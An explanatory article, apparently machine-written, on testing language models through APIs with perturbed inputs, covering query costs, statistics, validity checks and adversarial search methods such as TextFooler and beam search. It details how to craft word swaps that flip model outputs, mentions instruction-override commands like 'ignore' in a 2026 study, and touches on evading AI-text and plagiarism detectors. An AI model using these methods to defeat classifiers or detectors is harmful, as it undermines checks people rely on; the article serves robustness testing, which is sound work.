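# Query-efficient black-box testing of language models with perturbed inputs

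## What a tester can see through an API, and what a query costs

In black-box testing, the tester studies a language model only through its inputs and outputs. They send text to an API, the online interface through which a company sells access to its model, and read the response. The weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's servers. A query is one request and its response, and the target model is the model being tested.

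Much of this testing relies on perturbations, which are small changes to an original text (the base input) that should not change the correct answer, such as swapping in a synonym or adding a typing error. If a model labels "The service was slow but the food was superb" a positive review, but labels it negative when "excellent" replaces "superb", the tester has found a fault without knowing anything about the model's internals. The same technique can show how much a test score depends on the wording of the questions, and shifts in the answers can reveal that a provider has replaced one model with another without saying so. Every query costs money and takes time, so the tester works within a query budget, the maximum number of queries the task allows.

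### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the input and the answer so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The serving software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore write a model as a conditional distribution π(y | x; φ), the probability of answer y given input x and settings φ.

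The setting that matters most here is temperature, which controls how random the draw is. The model first computes a raw score zᵢ for every token i. In the standard formula, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, take as their starting point, the probability of token i at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no", and its raw score for "yes" is one unit higher than its score for "no". It answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. If the two scores are exactly equal, each token has a 50% chance at every temperature.

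A repeat, meaning another query with exactly the same input, can bring a different answer because the software samples again. Even a temperature of 0 does not quite eliminate this variation. In 2025, Anthropic warned in its API documentation that at this setting "the results will not be fully deterministic". Chauvin and colleagues, citing work by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, report that one cause is how servers batch requests. The batch size varies with the load, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

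The model behind an endpoint can also change while the endpoint's name stays the same. An endpoint is an API address that serves a model together with its hidden settings and software. According to Google's changelog, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.6 Flash since October 8, 2026.

If the answer flips after a synonym swap, the cause may be the synonym or random variation between samples. A tester can distinguish the two only by repeating the queries, which uses up the query budget.

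### Levels of access

How much a single query teaches depends on what the API returns.

| Access | What the tester sees | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | The chosen option, such as "positive" | Any sign that a perturbation has moved the model towards another answer, until the label flips |
| Text only | The whole written answer | The probability of that answer, except as an estimate from many repeats |
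| Scores | Probabilities for some tokens, usually the likeliest few | Gradients and internal states |
| Full weights | Everything inside the tester's own copy | Proof that a remote endpoint runs that same copy |

Researchers also call label-only access "hard-label", and score access "soft-label" or "grey-box". Access to the weights is "white-box". Only white-box access provides gradients, which give the direction of input change that moves the answer most. Without them, a tester has to find that direction by trial and error.

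Seeing scores as well as text saves a tester many queries. Suppose the model says "yes" with probability 70%. A tester who sees only text and sends the same prompt 100 times will usually estimate this probability to within about nine percentage points. An API that returns scores gives the probability in one query, usually as a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability, here about −0.36).

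### Which current APIs still return probabilities

Few of the newest models from the leading providers return log-probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* still lists an option to include them with an answer. But under the migration rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove that option and temperature unless the reasoning effort is "none". (Reasoning effort controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers.) GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so developers cannot use the option with them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, which implies that a tester can still get log-probabilities from them with reasoning switched off.

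Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's API talk to its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. It also ignores the seed, a number that fixes the random draws on some systems. On Claude 4.7 and later models, any temperature below 1 produces an error. Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature when using Claude Fable 5.2, and they cannot turn off that model's thinking.

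Google has both added and removed API features that testers use. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform Vertex AI in July 2025. A developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later asked on Google's forum why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. The reply, apparently from Google staff, was that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. The 2.5 models remain available, but since September 2026 only to people who were already using them. Google is also withdrawing temperature, and its migration guide tells developers to remove it from requests to Gemini 4.

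A tester of these newest models therefore works with text alone and cannot turn the randomness down. The tester also cannot get a discount on repeats by asking for several answers in one request. The Anthropic layer accepts only one answer per request, and the Gemini 4 instructions remove the option of asking for more. Methods that need score access still work on older models, some smaller ones and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Even then, the host decides what to return, and Chauvin and colleagues note that only a fraction of public endpoints provide log-probabilities.

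### Four ways to count the cost

Papers on query efficiency usually count queries, but providers charge by the token, so the count is misleading unless the methods being compared send similar texts to the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a query with 200 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, costs 2.7 cents, and ten thousand such queries cost $270. Output accounts for 2.5 of the 2.7 cents.

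The monitoring scheme of Chauvin and colleagues sends very short inputs and reads a single output token. It makes 15 queries every hour, or about 131,000 a year, and they put the yearly cost at $2.20 at the prices of OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model. The same number of queries at 2.7 cents each would cost about $3,500. A "query-efficient" method that uses long reasoned answers can therefore easily cost more than a method that makes more queries with short answers.

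Token counts are also hard to compare across models, because each model family splits text into tokens in its own way. Anthropic says that the same text produces roughly 30% more tokens on Claude Fable 5.1 than on models older than Claude Opus 4.7. Money is the most comparable unit for someone planning a test, but dollar figures date quickly because prices change. Reports of an experiment are most useful when they give the number of queries and the tokens per query, so that readers can work out the current price.

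A test may also require computation on the tester's own machine. Zhu and colleagues assume a tester who pays for every call to the remote endpoint but has a local copy of the model that the endpoint is supposed to serve. The tester can draw as many answers from the local copy as the hardware allows. Their test takes one answer per input from the endpoint and many from the local copy. This keeps the API bill small, but the tester needs hardware that can run the model and cannot get a local copy if the model's weights are secret.

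### Thousands of variants, few queries

A tester can generate perturbed inputs without querying the target model. If ten words in a base input have four acceptable synonyms each, then each position can hold any of five words, counting the original, which gives 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible texts. The search space is the set of all perturbed texts that the permitted changes allow for one base input. An ordinary computer can list them all or draw a random few thousand.

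The tester then filters the generated texts locally. A program can delete duplicates and reject variants that break the grammar or change the meaning. A small model on the tester's own machine can rank the rest by how likely they seem to make the target model fail. Of 5,000 generated texts, perhaps 50 go to the API. The ranking can be wrong because it comes from a different model than the target. Only the 50 texts sent provide evidence about the target, and because the tester picked them as likely to cause failures, their failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate for the other 4,950.

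### Three questions with different needs

How many queries are enough depends on what the tester wants to know.

One example is enough to show that a failing variant exists, provided that it still fails on repeats. If one variant in a hundred fails, a tester who picks at random needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Attack algorithms use each answer to choose the next variant and are designed to find a failure much sooner. A search that finds no failures is less conclusive. After 299 random variants without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the variants fail, which in a space of ten million could still be tens of thousands.

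To measure how much wording matters on average, a tester needs a representative sample of variants, because a single failure is almost no help. Estimating a failure rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 385 independent queries. Halving the margin to two and a half points takes four times as many. A search that looks for the worst wordings would overstate how fragile the model is on average.

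To check whether two endpoints behave alike, a tester compares the distributions of their answers. The number of queries needed depends on how far apart the distributions are and on whether the chosen inputs reveal the difference. A large difference shows up within a few dozen answers. No number of queries can prove that the endpoints always behave alike, because they could agree on every input the tester sent and differ on the next one.

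### Statistical terms, with 20 answers from each endpoint

Suppose a tester sends the same yes/no question 20 times to each of two endpoints. Endpoint A answers "yes" 10 times and endpoint B answers "yes" 16 times. The endpoints may be running different models, or the gap may be due to chance.

The null hypothesis is the assumption of no difference, which here means that both endpoints say "yes" with the same probability. (Zhu and colleagues use a broader version, in which the two distributions are equal for every possible input.) We can estimate how often chance alone would produce the observed gap by pooling all 40 answers, shuffling them and dealing them into two groups of 20. A gap of six or more turns up in about 10% of shuffles. That share is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that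 the endpoints are the same, which also depends on how common swapped models are.

A tester needs a decision rule, such as reporting a difference whenever the counts are at least seven apart. If both endpoints return "yes" half the time, a tester using this rule will still report a difference in 3.8% of trials. Many researchers accept a false alarm rate like this of up to 5%. The rate applies to each test separately, so someone who runs 20 independent tests at 5% each has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed.

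Power is the probability that the rule detects a difference that exists. If A says "yes" 50% of the time and B 80%, the seven-apart rule detects the difference in only 44% of trials. The tester in the example, with a gap of six, would have missed it. So a "no difference" result from 20 answers per endpoint is weak evidence against even a 30-percentage-point gap. With 60 answers per endpoint and a threshold of 12, power rises to about 90% at nearly the same false alarm rate.

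Power depends on the threshold, which makes methods with different thresholds hard to compare, so researchers often report the ROC AUC instead. Each pair of endpoints gets a score, here the gap between the two counts. The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of different endpoints scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of identical ones, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 20 answers from each endpoint and the percentages above, the ROC AUC is about 0.85. The power of 44% describes the same data and is the relevant figure for a tester who has to keep false alarms below 5%.

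## Which changes to a text count as valid perturbations

A changed answer counts as a failure only if the correct answer stayed the same. For example, if a tester replaces "superb" with "edible" in the review "The service was slow but the food was superb", a model that now labels the review negative has made no mistake. The tester has to decide which changes to allow and how to check them, and published failure rates depend heavily on those decisions.

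### The four parts of a test

Much of the research on this problem comes from adversarial attacks, which search deliberately for small changes that make a model fail. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, presented a toolkit that builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function defines success, for example any wrong label.
- The transformation generates changed texts, for example by swapping words for entries in a thesaurus.
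- The constraints reject changed texts that break a rule, such as a minimum similarity to the base input.
- The search method chooses which of the remaining texts to send to the target model, and in what order.

TextFooler, one of the 16 published attacks broken down into these four parts, swaps words for near-synonyms. When it changed "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", a review classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, went from 99% positive to 100% negative. The same four parts also describe a test with no adversary. To survey how much wording matters, a tester can set any change of answer as the goal and use random draws as the search method.

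### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The service was slow but the food was superb. |
| Characters | The servcie was slow but the food was supreb. |
| Synonym | The service was sluggish but the food was superb. |
| Paraphrase | We waited a long time, but what we ate was outstanding. |
| Format | --- The service was slow but the food was superb. --- |
| Added irrelevant text | The restaurant is next to a bank. The service was slow but the food was superb. |

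*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an open-source IBM tool with 68 perturbations in 11 families. Most are simple rules that run on the tester's own machine in a few dozen microseconds, but paraphrasing requires a language model. Some character changes are invisible to people, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, but they change the tokens that the model receives. In one of Tran's examples, doubled spaces changed a model's answer to "Which of these objects is opaque?" from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

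### How many texts a few synonyms produce

The earlier count for ten words with four synonyms each extends to any text, so W words with T substitutes each give (T + 1)^W texts. One of these is the base input, which leaves (T + 1)^W − 1 perturbed texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula. For 20 words with 10 substitutes each, it gives 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, perturbed texts. Sending them all at a billion queries per second would take about 21,000 years.

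Constraints cut this number down. If G(x) is the set of texts that the transformation can generate from base input x, the search space is

S(x) = { x′ in G(x) : x′ satisfies every constraint }

Allowing at most two word changes leaves 19,200 of the texts above. If a stricter synonym check instead halves the substitutes to five per word, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ texts remain, roughly 1/184,000 of the original number. Yoo and colleagues point out that looser constraints leave more candidates, so a search is more likely to find one that makes the target model fail. The attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a failure, can therefore rise even if the model and search method stay the same.

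### What has to stay the same

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), from the same Virginia group, sorts the constraints into four types and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" breaks the constraint on meaning, while "Shall I compares thee" breaks only the one on grammar. Scrambling the spelling breaks a limit on how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks the constraint that a change should not make a reader suspect tampering. Which constraints matter depends on the purpose. Typing errors are a fair test of a customer-service chatbot, but a student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar.

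A change that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps the correct answer, but not always. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much wording affects benchmark scores, therefore counts a perturbation as valid for a task if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to reach it. This definition is better for questions with known answers because a checker can apply it to each question separately. It also covers added irrelevant text, which changes the input's meaning but not the answer. Open-ended requests have no single correct answer, so testers have to judge whether a perturbation keeps the meaning.

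### Checking similarity with embeddings

No one can read millions of variants, so testers automate the check. They usually use an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Testers then compute the cosine similarity between the original's list and the variant's, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. They reject variants that score below a threshold.

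This check works poorly on negation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tests a filter from working software that accepts a rewritten instruction if it scores at least 0.60. The filter accepted all 15 faithful rewrites and all 56 that changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changing the threshold barely helped, and the best setting sorted the two groups with an average accuracy of 57%, where chance is 50%.

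This happens because reversing an instruction takes only a word or two, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In the test sets that Frias built, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a full restatement about 0.06. When reversals and paraphrases had equal overlap, the two best embedding models told them apart with a ROC AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. Embeddings therefore carry some information about negation, but a fixed similarity threshold mostly detects shared wording. The test sets were small, with ten pairs for each combination, but a worked example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) is consistent with these results. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

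High average similarity is therefore weak evidence that a set of perturbations is valid. Romanou and colleagues report an average of 0.962 for the perturbations in *Brittlebench*, almost exactly the score of the reversed drug instruction, although the two figures come from different embedding models and are not strictly comparable. The case that the *Brittlebench* perturbations are valid depends on the paper's other checks.

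Numbers are at least as hard for embedding models. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues gave 13 models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) suggests a reason. In 19 of 24 models, the similarity score for two numbers tracked their shared digits or tokens more than their numerical closeness. For arithmetic problems, requiring every number to stay the same works better than using an embedding, but it misses changes in the words around the numbers. For example, if Anna has 12 eggs and Ben has 4 more, Ben has 16. Changing "more" to "fewer" gives him 8 without altering either number.

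### Checking word class, grammar and fluency

Many attacks also require a substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word, so that an adverb replaces an adverb. TextFooler combines this rule with similarity checks on both the word and the sentence. It still changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a lukewarm film review. BERT's label went from negative to positive, which counted as a successful attack even though the new wording is more favorable to the film. Sentiment words are a hard case because near-synonyms differ in strength and tone, as when TextFooler turned a "powerful" story into a "pompous" one.

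A grammar checker catches a different kind of error, such as "A grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler also produced. It does not flag "a winter's day", which is grammatical, and it rejects typing errors that a tester may want to keep.

Fluency checks use a second language model to measure how unexpected a text is. The standard measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) used a related rule with GPT-2, rejecting a swap if the new word's log-probability was lower than the old word's by 2 or more, which made the new word at least 7.4 times less likely.

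Antonyms easily pass such a check because they fit the same sentences. Morris showed this by replacing words with their antonyms, turning "Two men are sitting down" into "Two women are standing down". The new sentence passed both the fluency rule and a sentence-similarity check. The target model had to judge whether the sentence followed from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side. It correctly changed its answer to "contradiction", but a standard attack would have counted the change as a model error. Morris calls such texts second-order adversarial examples because they fool the checker, not the target model.

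### Asking a judge

A person or a language model can read both texts and judge whether the change matters. The wording of the question affects the answer. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to rate two sentences as "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They recommend asking instead whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Language models used as judges have the same problem. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. All seven penalised negation more than a swapped name or a swap of "and" and "or". But GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave nearly perfect scores when the negated sentence was in the middle of a 19-sentence document. Those scores may be reasonable for the document as a whole, but they are useless for a test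 whose answer depends on the negated sentence.

Romanou and colleagues checked more narrowly whether the change had removed or altered information needed for the correct answer. Using GPT-5, they found only five such cases among 2,400 questions with typing errors, deleted small words, or merged or split words. In some, the perturbation had broken up "greater than" or deleted "of" or "to" between two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time.

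Results for looser rewrites are less reassuring. Tran used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge, and it rated every formatting change but only 74% of word-level changes as preserving meaning. These rates come from six base inputs, and at least one verdict looks wrong, since the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), a human audit of 50 paraphrases that a language model had written to be harmless found 36 strictly valid and 43 acceptable under a lenient standard. A model that changed its answer on 10% of such paraphrases might therefore have made no mistakes. Paraphrase quality varies between projects. In *Brittlebench*, about 98% of experts' ratings for GPT-4o's paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

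### What human judges found in 2020

Morris and colleagues used human judges to examine two attack methods said to preserve meaning: TextFooler, run against BERT, and GeneticAttack, run against an older type of neural network. Crowdworkers rated 100 successful attacks per method and dataset, with ten ratings for each pair of original and perturbed texts. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree" that the change preserved the meaning, TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. Overall, 38% of the perturbed texts contained new grammatical errors. For short film reviews, judges could tell original from perturbed texts 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

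The group then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. This required a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, along with a grammar checker. With the same search method, TextFooler's success rate across five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The word-similarity check made the largest difference. Without it, success rose again to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added less than two percentage points. The fall in success with the checks in place shows that the original rates were a poor measure of how often a harmless change would fool BERT. Some of the lost successes may still have been valid, because a strict threshold also rejects some good synonyms.

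Loose constraints also distorted a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but under identical constraints GeneticAttack's search method found slightly more failures than TextFooler's (12.0% compared with 10.6% on film reviews with the strict settings). It used about 4,400 queries per text, compared with 27 for TextFooler's.

### A 2026 study that filtered its tests

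Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built the filtering into the test. The study started with 100 grade-school arithmetic problems with known answers, and a language model rewrote each in seven ways at five levels of severity. Six kinds of rewrite were meant to leave the answer unchanged: paraphrases, typing errors, format changes, irrelevant sentences, longer background text and conflicting instructions. The seventh made the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to say that it had no answer.

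Each candidate had to pass several checks. A program confirmed that the numbers needed for the answer were still present. For four of the families, a language model then checked that the new text still implied the original. A further judge checked that the meaning had not changed, that added text was irrelevant, or that a problem meant to be unanswerable was unanswerable. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed (78.9%). For most families, the severity level was based on a measurement of how much of the text had changed, not on the level requested.

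Four models then answered every test once and every original problem three times, 4,773 queries per model. None of the four is current. Golsefid summarised the results with a stability score, which gives more weight to larger changes:

stability = Σᵢ cᵢmᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one (with partial credit on the unanswerable problems), and mᵢ is the share of the character sequence that changed. A model that is right on a text with m = 0.4 and wrong on one with m = 0.1 has 50% accuracy but a stability of 0.8. The collapse point is the lowest severity level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. The table gives stability, with the collapse point in brackets if there was one.

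| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (accuracy) | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Typing errors | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Format | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Longer background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
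| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |
| Unanswerable problems | 0.695 (3) | 0.662 (3) | 0.709 (3) | 0.768 (5) |

The two stronger models handled every ordinary perturbation at every level. Of the weaker models, GPT-4o mini failed on added text and Phi-4 mini on typing errors, a difference that a single average would have hidden. Phi-4 mini scored higher with longer background than on the original problems, perhaps because some problems yielded more admitted tests than others.

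All four models collapsed only on conflicting instructions and unanswerable problems, the two families that least fit the definition of a perturbation. An unanswerable problem has a different correct response from the original. The worst results came from problems with an impossible premise, which three of the models recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. Conflicting instructions included commands such as "ignore" and "you must", and the study counted any answer but the original one as wrong, though a user who adds such a command might want the model to obey it. The grading adds further doubt because GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, scored the responses to unanswerable problems, and no one compared its verdicts, or those of the validity judges, with human ones.

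## Searching for a failure when the model returns scores

With score access, a tester can tell that a perturbation is working before the label flips. If swapping one word in a negative film review lowers the probability of "negative" from 90% to 68%, the tester can keep that swap and build on it. Search methods measure this progress with a scoring function:

score(x′) = 1 − F_y(x′)

Here F_y(x′) is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label y for the perturbed text x′. In the example, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.32. With two possible labels, the model fails once the score passes 0.5.

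Researchers compared the main search methods on BERT and smaller classifiers, so the success rates can't be used to predict how well the methods work on current models. The formulas for how the number of queries grows with text length apply to any model that returns scores.

### TextFooler on a twelve-word review

TextFooler, presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), flipped a small neural network's label for a film review by replacing three words. The original review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". The table shows how such a search proceeds, using the three real substitutions but invented probabilities and numbers of candidates.

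| Step | Queries | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Send the original review | 1 | 90% |
| Delete each of the 12 words in turn, to rank them | 12 | 90% (the deletions are temporary) |
| Try 4 substitutes for "contrived", keep "engineered" | 4 | 68% |
| Look for substitutes for "estranged", find none that pass the checks | 0 | 68% |
| Try 3 substitutes for "totally", keep "fully" | 3 | 57% |
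| Try 2 substitutes for "situations", keep "circumstances" | 2 | 46%, so the label flips |

The ranking step measures the importance of word i as the drop in probability when the word is missing:

Iᵢ = F_y(x) − F_y(x without word i)

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's importance score, which doubles the score when there are only two labels. It then sorts the words by importance and discards function words such as "the".

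TextFooler goes through the remaining words in order of importance and looks up to 50 near-synonyms for each. It queries the model only with substitutes that pass its local checks on word class and similarity. If none of them flips the label, the search keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word. If several flip it, the search returns whichever of the resulting texts is most similar to the original.

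The example takes 22 queries. Jin and colleagues report average query counts against BERT of 166 for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words, or roughly five to eight queries per word.

### Four broader searches

TextFooler searches greedily, taking the best available step and never reversing it. It also ranks the words by importance only once, at the start, although replacing one word can change how much the others matter. Other methods use more queries to avoid these limits.

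Full greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word in each round, without a ranking step, and keeps the single best change. Beam search does the same but keeps several texts after each round, for example the best eight, so a change that looks second-best at first can still lead to a failure.

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) introduced genetic search for text in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The search maintains a population of 60 texts for up to 20 generations. To make a new text, it picks two parents, favouring those closest to a failure, and takes each word from one parent or the other at random. It then replaces a random word with the substitute that brings the text closest to a failure. In one film review, the search replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and changed two other words, which shifted a small network's prediction from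 78% negative to 60% positive.

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) adapts particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocking birds. The adapted method uses 60 texts and up to 20 rounds. Each text is changed to be more like its own best version so far and the best version found across all 60. The emphasis shifts from the text's own best to the shared best as the rounds go on. Random substitutions add variety, but a text stops receiving them once half its words differ from the base input.

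The table gives the order of growth of the query count. W is the number of words, T the number of permitted substitutes per word, b the number of texts that beam search carries forward, p the population size and g the number of rounds. The last column is for 20 words with 10 substitutes each, assuming each word can change at most once.

| Search method | Order | Queries for W = 20, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
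| Greedy with word ranking | W × T | up to 220 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | up to 2,100 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | up to 15,400 |
| Genetic, p = 60, g = 20 | g × p × T | about 12,000 |
| Particle swarm, p = 60, g = 20 | g × p × W × T | about 240,000 |

Word ranking needs 20 deletions and at most 20 × 10 substitutions, for a maximum of 220 queries. Full greedy search tries 20 words in the first round, 19 in the second and so on, which gives 10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100 queries. Beam search starts with 200 queries from the base input and then expands eight texts per round, which adds 8 × 10 × (19 + 18 + … + 1) = 15,200. The figures for the last two methods come from multiplying out the orders. All five searches stop as soon as the label flips, so a successful search usually takes far fewer queries than the maximum.

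Longer inputs increase the number of queries most for full greedy and beam search. With 40 words, the maximum doubles to 440 queries for word ranking and almost quadruples to 8,200 for full greedy search.

### A comparison in equal search spaces

Papers that introduced a new search method often also changed the permitted substitutions, so their success rates were not comparable. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues ran all the methods in the same search spaces. They attacked BERT and an older type of network on up to three datasets, with three sources of substitutes, making 15 combinations in all. They also tested a version of TextFooler's search that goes through the words in random order instead of ranking them.

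The table shows the results for BERT on Yelp reviews. WordNet is a database of synonyms, and HowNet is a dictionary that matches words by basic units of meaning. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| Search method | WordNet: success | WordNet: queries | HowNet: success | HowNet: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Ranking by deletion | 54.3% | 238 | 91.9% | 364 |
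| Full greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 67.3% | 9,674 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

The number of extra queries needed for each additional success rises quickly as the success rate increases. With WordNet, moving from deletion ranking to full greedy search takes about 9,000 extra queries per additional success, and moving from beam search to particle swarm takes about 200,000. Genetic search is a poor choice at any query budget, since it used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one.

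### Why random order does so well

With WordNet substitutes, trying words in random order succeeds as often as deletion ranking and uses half as many queries. Both searches try every permitted substitute for a word and keep the best. If the number of changed words is unlimited, neither search fails until it has gone through the whole text, and the two tend to end with similar substitutions. Ranking mainly affects how soon a success comes, and it takes one query per word before the first substitution, or about 150 queries for a typical Yelp review.

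*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) gives the strict constraints as another reason. In one of the search spaces, a substitute needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word. Words in the vocabulary then have an average of only 0.72 substitutes, and those with at least one have an average of 2.63. A word without substitutes needs no queries in the substitution step, but deletion ranking still uses a query on it.

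Their results on short film reviews fit this explanation. With the constraints, random order took 12.5 queries per success and deletion ranking took 30.2, at almost equal success rates of about 17%. Without constraints, each word had up to 50 substitutes, so a poor choice of word wasted many queries. Random order then took 173 queries and deletion ranking took 148.

Random order changes words that contribute nothing. In the WordNet results above, it altered 11.2% of the words in a review, compared with 9.4% for deletion ranking. When Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words equal, BERT still labelled 68.3% of film reviews correctly after the random attack, but only 11.5% after TextFooler's. The 20-point gap with HowNet may have a related cause. The altered review has to stay similar to the original as a whole, so useless early changes can leave too little room for useful ones.

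A tester who only wants to know whether a failure exists can therefore start by trying words in random order if the constraints are strict. Ranking the words is worth the extra queries if each word has many substitutes or if the failing text should differ as little as possible from the original.

### The best method depends on the budget

Yoo and colleagues also calculated success rates at different query budgets. At the smallest budgets, random order had a higher success rate than deletion ranking on the longer texts. With 100 queries and a 150-word review, deletion ranking runs out of queries before it tries a single substitute. At larger budgets, deletion ranking overtook random order, and at still larger budgets, full greedy and beam search overtook both. Genetic search and particle swarm lagged behind.

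Full greedy search usually needs more queries than word ranking, but on short texts it can need fewer. In one test, BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the constraints left very few substitutes. Full greedy search needed 7 queries per success and deletion ranking needed 22, because trying every substitute took fewer queries than ranking the words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and word ranking for anything longer.

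More queries do not help a greedy search if no single word swap moves the score. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a greedy word-swap attack on a detector of AI-generated text. On 49 of 50 texts, no swap lowered the detector's score enough to be worth making, which suggests that the detector relied on the whole text rather than a few telltale words.

### Ranking long texts by halves

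Deletion ranking spends most of its queries on words that don't matter. *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) searches for the important word by halving the text. The method deletes each half in turn, keeps the half whose removal lowers the probability more, and repeats until one word remains. This takes about 2 × log₂(W) queries for a text of W words, or 16 for 256 words. On 1,000 film reviews, the method found its first word in 17 queries on average, compared with 231 for deleting each word in turn.

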